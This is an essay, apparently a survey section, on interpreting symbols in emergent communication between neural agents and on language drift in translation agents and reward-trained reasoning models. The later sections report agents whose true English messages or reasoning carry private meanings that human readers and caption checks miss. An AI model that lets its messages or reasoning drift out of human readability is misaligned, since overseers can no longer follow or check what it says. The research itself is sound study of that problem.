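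Bouchacourt and Baroni tested the agents on 4,610 new photographs, which form about 10.6 million pairs. They expected the agents to become more like each other and more like the input, because the image-recognition network had learned to tell object categories apart. In the successful same-image runs, the sender and receiver agreed almost completely with each other (0.98), but each scored only 0.33 with the input. In the four failed runs, the agents agreed much less with each other (0.39) and stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). Results were similar in the different-image game, where successful agents scored 0.90 with each other and about 0.4 with the input.

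Pictures of the same concept were less alike in the sender than in the input. Their average similarity was 1.94 standard deviations above the average for all pairs in the input, but only 0.57 above it in the sender. Two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. These results are evidence against the harmless explanation that the agents merged all dogs into one representation because they never have to tell one dog from another. Merging would have made pictures of the same concept more alike.

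Those two examples are among the pairs that changed most, out of millions. The averages are a better guide, and they are less damning. Two pictures of the same concept were still more alike for the sender than an average pair. In the different-image game, pictures from the same broad category, such as mammals or furniture, became slightly more alike, with their similarity rising from 0.61 to 0.75.

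### Symbols for random noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random numbers from a normal distribution, scaled to the same overall size as the photographs' numbers. The agents got no further training. The table gives the share of games won by the best run of each type, where guessing would win 50%:

| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
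| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Noise contains no dogs or chairs, so the agents can't have needed such concepts to win these games. Bouchacourt and Baroni infer that the agents hadn't extracted any concept-level information in training and were comparing low-level properties of the inputs.

They also gave the sender 1,000 pairs of noise inputs twice, first with one input as the target and then with the other. The sender's most probable symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. They take this as a sign that the sender compares the two inputs rather than describing the target by itself.

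The 99% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A sender that described only the target would usually change its symbol too, because the target has changed. Winning also requires most of these changes, since the receiver would have to guess if the symbol were the same whichever item was the target. Agents that win 95% of their games must therefore change symbols for about 90% of pairs.

These agents had 100 symbols, but Bouchacourt and Baroni report the same patterns with vocabularies from 2 to 1,000. With two symbols, a sender that ignored the distractor would give two random inputs the same symbol at least half the time, so a success rate near 99% would require the sender to compare the target with the distractor. A more direct test would keep the target and change only the distractor. If the symbol changed, it couldn't be a name for the target alone.

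### What is left of the label

Success on noise shows that the protocol can work without concepts, but the symbols could still be related to concepts when the agents get photographs. Suppose the sender scores each input by how animal-like it is, and sends symbol 1 if the target has the higher score and symbol 2 if it has the lower. A dog might score 5 and a car −5, while two noise inputs might score 0.3 and −0.2. Neither noise input is anything like an animal, but one still scores higher, so a receiver that uses the same scores can pick out the target. People can similarly agree on which of two clouds looks more like a dog.

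The other results also suggest that some information about concepts remained. Agents trained on identical photographs still won 72% of games when they got different photographs of the same concepts. Details of one picture can't explain this, although shared features such as fur might.

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, trained pairs of agents on 1.3 million photographs. The sender sent one symbol for an image, and the receiver had to pick out that image from among 127 others. When tested on noise images, one pair succeeded 43.4% of the time, against 0.8% by chance, yet its symbols were associated with the categories of real photographs significantly more than expected by chance. Another pair, which shared a single vision network, succeeded on noise 84.7% of the time, but its symbols were not significantly associated with the categories.

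The noise test therefore counts against the claims that agents mean by a symbol what English speakers mean by "dog" and that the symbol keeps the same role on any new input. It doesn't refute the correlation between symbol and label in the original games. If a sender used symbol 7 mostly for dogs in a few thousand games with photographs, DOG is still a fair summary of those games.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, help to explain why a referential game allows arbitrary codes. Their sender doesn't get the distractors. With one distractor, an ideal receiver has to guess only when both candidates would get the same message, so its error rate is

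½ Σₘ P(m)²,

where P(m) is how often the sender uses message m. Only the frequencies matter. A sender that assigned 100 equally common messages to pictures at random could win 99.5% of its games, if the receiver knew the assignment.

The result differs when the receiver has to reconstruct the picture and is penalized by the squared distance from the original. Its best guess is then the average of all the pictures that get the same message, so the sender does best by giving similar pictures the same message. Ben Zion and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every optimal code for reconstruction groups similar inputs, whereas some optimal codes for picking a target do not.

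In practice, agents assigned messages to pictures less arbitrarily than the theory allows. With handwritten digits, the spread among pictures given the same message was 31% lower than under a random assignment for agents that picked a target, and 64% lower for agents that reconstructed the picture.

### Inputs that already list colour and shape

The objection applies most strongly to photographs, which contain many features with no English name. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) points out that a sender given raw images has to separate factors such as shape and colour by itself. In OpenAI's simulated world, the agents receive colour and position as separate items, with no textures or backgrounds. A researcher who suspects that GREEN stands for something else therefore has only a few other candidates to check. OpenAI's test with landmarks in new colours was a small check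 of this kind.

Dessì and colleagues write that the noise result partly explains why later studies tended to use such controlled inputs, which make a degenerate code easier to detect. But a list of attributes doesn't guarantee a code that suits English labels, since the agents that memorized a codebook for 64 objects also received colours, shapes and styles. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) add that agents form their own representations of even these inputs, and that these can drift just as representations of photographs can.

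### Making arbitrary codes harder to use

In *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, Mihai and Hare (2019) looked for training conditions that would discourage arbitrary codes. They compared such a code to hashing, in which a computer gives each file a short fingerprint that identifies it without describing it. Their sender used up to five symbols to tell the receiver about a small photograph, and the receiver ranked 128 candidates by how well they fit the message.

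The photographs come from ten classes, such as cars. If the messages conveyed the class perfectly, pictures of the target's class would have an average rank of about 7. With pure hashing, the average would be 59.5, because only the target would rank highly. The researchers also counted how many of the receiver's top five pictures were of the target's class. They give this count as 1 for pure hashing, but if the other four pictures were chosen at random, it would average about 1.4.

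| Vision network and task | Games won | Target's class in top five | Average rank of target's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained to classify objects | 88% | 1.84 | 46.6 |
| Learned in the game | 89% | 1.53 | 54.0 |
| Learned, with noise added to the sender's picture | 94% | 1.5 | 57.1 |
| Learned, with the sender's picture rotated | 92% | 1.6 | 56.0 |
| Learned, receiver also guesses the rotation | 64% | 1.84 | 45.6 |
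| Learned, sender also guesses the rotation | 69% | 2.05 | 43.4 |

For agents that learned to process images from scratch, changing the sender's picture did little by itself. The agents apparently found identifying details that survived the changes. In games with both noise and rotation, it helped more to add a second task, guessing how far the picture had been turned. A network has to recognize something about cars to tell that one is upside down.

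When the sender had this task, the average rank was about 31% of the way from pure hashing to perfect classes, compared with 10% in the plain game. The agents also won far fewer games. Each row describes a single trained model, so small differences may be due to luck.

Dessì and colleagues got better results by changing only the pictures. They randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the photographs, separately for each agent. The agents' success rate on ordinary photographs fell from 91.2% to 81.5%, but their success rate on noise fell from 43.4% to exactly chance. The association between symbols and categories rose from 0.50 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

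They caution that the agents' failure on noise isn't enough to show that the symbols have human meanings. When they looked at random photographs for the most common symbols, some groups were easy to describe, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark. English has phrases for these groups but no single words, and BIRD would be too broad a label for the first.

### How vision and language shape each other

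A label can also reflect how an agent learned to process images before the game began. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, using 64 objects that differ in colour, size and shape. They first trained vision networks to recognize the objects, and biased some of the networks by changing the correct answers used in training. For a colour bias, the answer for a tiny red cylinder put 40% of the weight on that object and spread the other 60% over the 15 other red objects, which taught the network to treat red objects as similar.

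Agents with these networks then played a referential game in which all three attributes mattered equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, their messages scored 0.87 on average for information about the attribute that their vision networks favoured, and 0.47 for the others. Networks without an added bias already favoured colour, and the messages of agents with those networks also carried more information about colour. This preference came from the vision networks, but a researcher who labelled the symbols with colour words could easily conclude that colour was especially useful in the game.

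The game also influenced the agents' vision. When Ohmer and colleagues let the vision networks keep learning during the game, an agent whose partner favoured shape came to represent shape better. They measured this with representational similarity analysis, using a list of each object's true attributes as the reference. The overall score of an ordinary network rose from 0.44 to an average of 0.52 when it learned an existing language, and to 0.54 when it was the receiver for a new one. The game didn't improve the overall score unless the networks also kept practising object recognition.

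Drifting away from the original input can therefore bring an agent closer to human attributes. A network can also score low against the true attributes and still recognize objects well. Before the game, these networks recognized more than 97% of objects correctly, although most of them scored only about 0.44. So Bouchacourt and Baroni's score of 0.33 doesn't mean that two thirds of the information about objects had disappeared.

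### The same checks with newer vision models

Kouwenhoven and colleagues repeated the tests with DINOv2, a more recent vision network that learned from images without labels. The agents' representations again became more like each other and less like the input. The same happened with two other vision networks and with every combination of vocabulary size and message length that the researchers tried. The agents also did better than chance when shown noise.

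Kouwenhoven and colleagues then penalized the agents during training whenever their representations drifted from the input or from each other. The penalty prevented the drift without reducing success on photographs, but the agents still did better than chance on noise. Agents can therefore succeed on noise even when their representations stay close to the input, which is another reason not to treat that success as proof that they have lost all information about objects. The penalty didn't help the agents tell apart pictures such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree.

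Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*. They used seven pretrained vision networks, and every combination of sender and receiver performed at chance on noise. Blurring photographs harmed communication much more than removing their colour, as one would expect if the messages were about recognizable objects. But the messages were lists of 64 continuous numbers, so the result may not apply to one-hot symbols.

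Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, tested how much of a picture an agent's messages preserve. They trained an image generator on photographs paired with the agent's eight-symbol messages, then had it produce pictures from new messages alone. The average DINOv2 similarity to the original photograph was 0.247, compared with 0.022 for random symbols and 0.438 for human captions. The sender also used DINOv2, which might have favoured its messages, but measuring similarity with two other networks gave the same ranking.

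The messages clearly carry a good deal of visual information that doesn't depend on the original receiver. Omoto and Taniguchi can't yet say whether that information concerns the identity of objects, their layout or their texture, so we can't use their score to choose between the labels DOG and "brown fur on grass".

The answer might also differ between the two agents. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) gave agents different vision networks and no shared reward. Each agent adopted the other's description of a photograph only if the description fitted its own representation well enough. The agents developed shared sequences that carried visual information, but they agreed less when their vision networks were less alike. With the most different networks, the sequences were fewer and coarser, and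 they matched one agent's way of arranging pictures better than the other's.

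## Whether people can read the labelled symbols

Researchers write labels for people, but in most of the tests described so far the reader was another network or, for Andreas and colleagues, a statistical model of a human listener. A few experiments have used real people as receivers, and the results depend heavily on where the English came from. A researcher can attach words to the symbols after training, as Mordatch and Abbeel did, or train the agents to use particular symbols for things with particular English names. In the second case, matching symbols to names is one of the goals of training, so we can ask how closely the agents met it.

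### Teaching the sender to name pictures

Lazaridou and colleagues tried the second approach in their photograph game by giving the "informed" sender an extra task. About half the time, it played the game as before. The rest of the time, it was trained to choose the correct name for a photograph from a list of 100 English names. The vocabulary also had 100 symbols, so each symbol had a name.

This means the symbols can no longer be renumbered freely. If symbol 3 is the name "dolphin" and symbol 7 is "fence", swapping them in both agents makes the sender call dolphins fences, which lowers its naming score. The paper mentions only that the two tasks shared the layers that process photographs. They presumably shared the final layer too, since otherwise nothing would tie a symbol's number to a name.

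The agents still won all their games. The sender used 88 symbols, compared with 38 for the same design without naming lessons, and purity rose from 41% to 70%. In 632 test games, the target was something the sender had learned to name. It sent the correct name in 47% of those games, where chance would give 1%.

That is far better than chance, but a reader who took each label as the name of the target would still be wrong 53% of the time. Some of these errors may be near misses, such as the name of a similar animal. The game gives the sender no reason to avoid near misses, because it rewards any symbol that leads the receiver to the right picture.

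### A dolphin for a stretch of sea

For a test with people, Lazaridou and colleagues kept the naming lessons but switched the agents' pictures to regions cut from photographs of everyday scenes. They picked 298 games in which the receiver had chosen correctly, three for nearly every symbol. Online participants saw the two pictures from each game with the English word for the symbol, and chose the picture that seemed more related to the word. Each pair got ten answers.

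People picked the right picture 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If readers guessed whenever they didn't understand the word, they understood it about 36% of the time. The result is far too strong to be luck (z = 16.75). It is also better than it sounds, because the sender's 100 words fit the pictures poorly. Other people had already described these regions in their own words, and their descriptions included any of the 100 words for only 25 of the 298 pairs.

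In one game, the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten participants chose the sea. In another, it used "fence" for a patch of land, and eight out of ten chose the land. Lazaridou and colleagues compare this to metonymy, in which people refer to a thing by the name of something connected with it, and find it encouraging that agents and people could both be this flexible.

But the participants supplied the connection themselves, because they knew that dolphins live in the sea and had only two pictures to choose from. The sender may not have made that connection. It had learned the name from photographs of dolphins, many of which probably contained a lot of water, and it may have come to use the symbol for large areas of blue. In that case WATER would be a better label than DOLPHIN, even though DOLPHIN scored ten out of ten. To check, one could give the sender an empty sea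 as the target and a dolphin on a plain background as the distractor. If it still sent "dolphin", the symbol would have more to do with the water than with the animal.

People who took the survey also had more help than readers of a transcript, because they could see the pictures. Someone who finds DOLPHIN in a transcript without pictures will assume there was a dolphin.

### Putting the symbols on a map

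Tucker and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to one-hot vectors. They argue that because these vectors are all equally far apart, agents that use them can't learn some desirable properties of language, such as similar forms for similar meanings. Their own agents learn a position for each symbol, and they tested whether people could make sense of those positions.

The agents played a referential game with small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Confusing two animals or two vehicles cost them only a quarter of the reward, while confusing an animal with a vehicle cost them all of it. The test with people then went like this:

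1. Set aside one kind of animal and one kind of vehicle.
2. Plot the symbols for the other eight kinds as points on a flat map, each with its English name.
3. Add the symbol for one of the two missing kinds as a red point without a name.
4. Show the participant a photograph of each missing kind and ask which one the red point refers to.

Participants were right 70% of the time on average. The researchers trained five pairs of agents, whose maps scored 49%, 70%, 74%, 76% and 79%. Other participants got a map made from a language model's representations of the English names, and they were right 66% of the time. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.073), but it becomes highly significant without the pair that scored 49%. That pair never learned to play well, which is a reason to drop it, but a method that fails in one run out of five is less useful to someone who has to label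 the result.

The task was also easier than reading a word, because one of the two photographs always showed an animal and the other a vehicle. Participants only had to notice whether the red point lay among the animals or the vehicles, two groups that the rewards had encouraged the agents to keep apart. A test with two missing animals would show whether readers can use the map to make finer distinctions. The study also had no one-hot group, but readers in that group could only have guessed, because one-hot vectors would give a map with no useful distances.

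In the other direction, Tucker and colleagues had people describe photographs in their own words. A language model turned each description into a point, and a listener that had learned to respond to points for English names had to pick the right photograph. It was right 70% of the time for familiar kinds of thing and 56% for kinds left out of its training. A one-hot listener couldn't be tested this way because it accepts only its own symbols as input.

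When agents talked only to each other, though, one-hot vectors did slightly better, with 96% against 93% for familiar kinds and 69% against 66% for new ones. This is less surprising because a receiver can learn similar embeddings for "cat" and "dog" whatever their one-hot vectors are. A researcher could plot those embeddings and give people the map, as Tucker and colleagues did with their symbols.

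Their argument is stronger for new messages. In another game, they gave an agent the midpoint between two learned symbols, and it often went to the midpoint between the two corresponding places. A one-hot code has no valid message between two symbols. A receiver given the blend (½, ½, 0) would average the two embeddings in its first layer, but the sender would never send that blend. The learned positions are also part of the message, so both agents use the same distances, whereas a map of the receiver's embeddings would describe only the receiver. One-hot vectors therefore hide relations between symbols from an outside reader, but the agents can still learn them.

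### People as teammates

In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022), Karten, Tucker and colleagues had people learn such a code by using it. In the game, a lost child on a grid sends one symbol, and a parent who can only see nearby squares has up to 20 steps to find the child. Agents trained on this game had divided the grid into patches, with one symbol for each. Each participant played 20 rounds as the child and 20 as the parent, with an agent in the other role. Participants saw the symbols as numbered points on a map, with no English.

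One group saw the learned positions on the map, so neighbouring points tended to stand for neighbouring patches. The one-hot group saw the same points, but the researchers assigned the symbols to them at random. Among the 76 participants whose data the researchers kept, teams needed an average of 12.74 steps with the learned positions and 13.64 with one-hot symbols (p = 0.017).

The difference came mainly from the rounds in which the person sent the symbol (13.09 steps against 14.54). It wasn't significant in the rounds in which the person had to interpret a symbol from the agent, where the figures would be about 12.4 and 12.7 if both roles count equally in the overall averages. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a meaningful map helps people write in the agents' code, but weak evidence that it helps them read it. Karten and colleagues suggest that human parents kept exploring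 when a message was no use, which would have made up for the bad message.

The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit. A shuffled map may mislead people who assume that neighbouring points have related meanings, so a plain numbered list would have been a fairer baseline. Participants chose faster as the rounds went on, but the researchers did not directly observe the teams getting better at the task.

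In a second game, people drove a car through a junction among cars driven by agents. A program translated the agents' messages into warning triangles on a map, so nobody had to learn a code. Too many messages could still hinder people, who got through safely in 74.6% of rounds when the agents sent messages constantly and in about 80% when the agents had learned to send half as many or fewer.

### Agents that start with English

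Agents trained from scratch are hard to read. Starting with agents that already know English may help, but reward can change how they use it. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes language drift, in which agents gradually lose the syntax and meanings of a language as they train to succeed at a task.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured this drift in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One agent translates a French caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both start out as ordinary translation models. The researchers then train them together to produce good German, without checking the English in between. Since the captions also exist in English, BLEU scores can show how far the agents' English has drifted.

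| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None after the initial lessons | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, for good German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for likely English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, with a further reward for fitting the photograph | 24.75 | 28.08 |

The English score fell by more than half when both agents trained for good German. Training only the second agent gave about three quarters of the improvement in German. The two extra rewards restored most of the English score and also produced the best German, so in this game the agents didn't need to drift from English to succeed.

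One of the drifted models used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the English reference had "child", although nothing in its training data connected the two words. The second agent had learned the new meaning and correctly wrote *Kind*, the German for "child", but a person reading the English would picture someone quite different.

That model's English was broken ("a punk sitting sitting on on a broken"), which gave readers a reason to doubt it. Rewarding a model for likely English removes much of that warning but doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meanings. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an invented agent that says "democracy is a political system" when it means two elephants and a lion. In models trained with this reward, they found fewer swapped words, but still some, and they found none once the message also had to fit the photograph. Lu and colleagues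 instead repeatedly train a copy of the agent on the task and have the original imitate the copy's messages, which reduced drift and improved performance.

### True sentences with a private meaning

A message can also mislead even when it is true and in perfect English. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) had speakers describe one of two similar cartoon scenes, and tested the messages on people and on the listener network that had trained with the speaker. A code learned from scratch worked 98% of the time with the trained listener but 50% of the time with people, the same as guessing. A speaker that first learned English captions and then trained freely for reward succeeded 82% of the time with the trained listener and 62% with people.

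The researchers then restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene, so that it could only choose which one to send. They compared three versions, which differed in how much of the agents' networks the reward could change:

| What the reward could change | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
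| Also the listener's vision | 96% | 88% |

As the two agents adapted to each other, the trained listener began to outperform the human listeners. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess. The trained listener picked the right scene. The agents had evidently come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, perhaps a yellow hat or a darker picture. The researchers call this pragmatic drift.

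The eight-point gap in the last row is too large to be due to chance. The fall from 92% to 88% among people is less certain, because it is slightly less than two standard errors if each figure rests on 400 answers, as for the other speakers in the paper. Checking the captions for grammar or accuracy would have revealed nothing, because people had written them all. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) tested its agents in games with people for the same reason, and measured drift by how far the agents fell short of two people playing together.

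### Drift in current language models

Newer models can change their language without further training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), agents playing referential games developed more efficient variants of English when prompted to. When training with a reward causes a model's language to drift, the change is harder to notice because nobody asked for it.

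Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measured language drift in the reasoning that language models write before they answer. A model writes this reasoning for its own use rather than as a message to another agent, but the incentive is similar because the reward depends only on the final answer, so the wording of the reasoning is free to change. They trained small versions of three models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school mathematics problems, either by reward or by imitating worked solutions.

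In one problem, a man takes his newly adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. The reward-trained Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount, and correctly answered that the grooming cost $70. Every sentence is normal English, but "the cost of the dog" has come to mean the cost of grooming it.

To measure such changes across many problems, Sullivan and Koller gave three other language models parts of the reasoning without the question and had them guess the answer. Reasoning from the reward-trained Llama and Gemma was harder to follow than that from the versions that had imitated solutions. Qwen's reasoning showed almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop once it had answered. Sullivan and Koller therefore conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour.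 Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following each other's reasoning after reward training, much as two pairs of agents can settle on different codes.

The readers here were models, and guessing an answer from unfinished reasoning is an indirect test of meaning. A text whose main calculation comes at the end would get a low score even if it used every word normally. The dog example shows a change of meaning, but the scores don't measure how common such changes are.

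Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can achieve. This sounds like bad news for anyone who wants readable agents, but it depends on how they define drift. For a problem x, they compare the probabilities that people would write each combination of reasoning and answer with the probabilities that the model would:

drift = E[D_KL(P_human(· | x) ‖ P_model(· | x))].

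Suppose people get a problem wrong 10% of the time. A model writes exactly as they do, except that it makes the same mistakes only 0.1% of the time. Its drift is

0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.001) + 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.999) ≈ 0.37 nats,

and this grows without limit as the mistakes disappear. The model's words mean what they always meant, and it counts as drifting only because it is right more often than people are. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model has to give up ordinary English to earn more reward, and in Lee and colleagues' translation game the agents that kept closer to English earned the better German scores.
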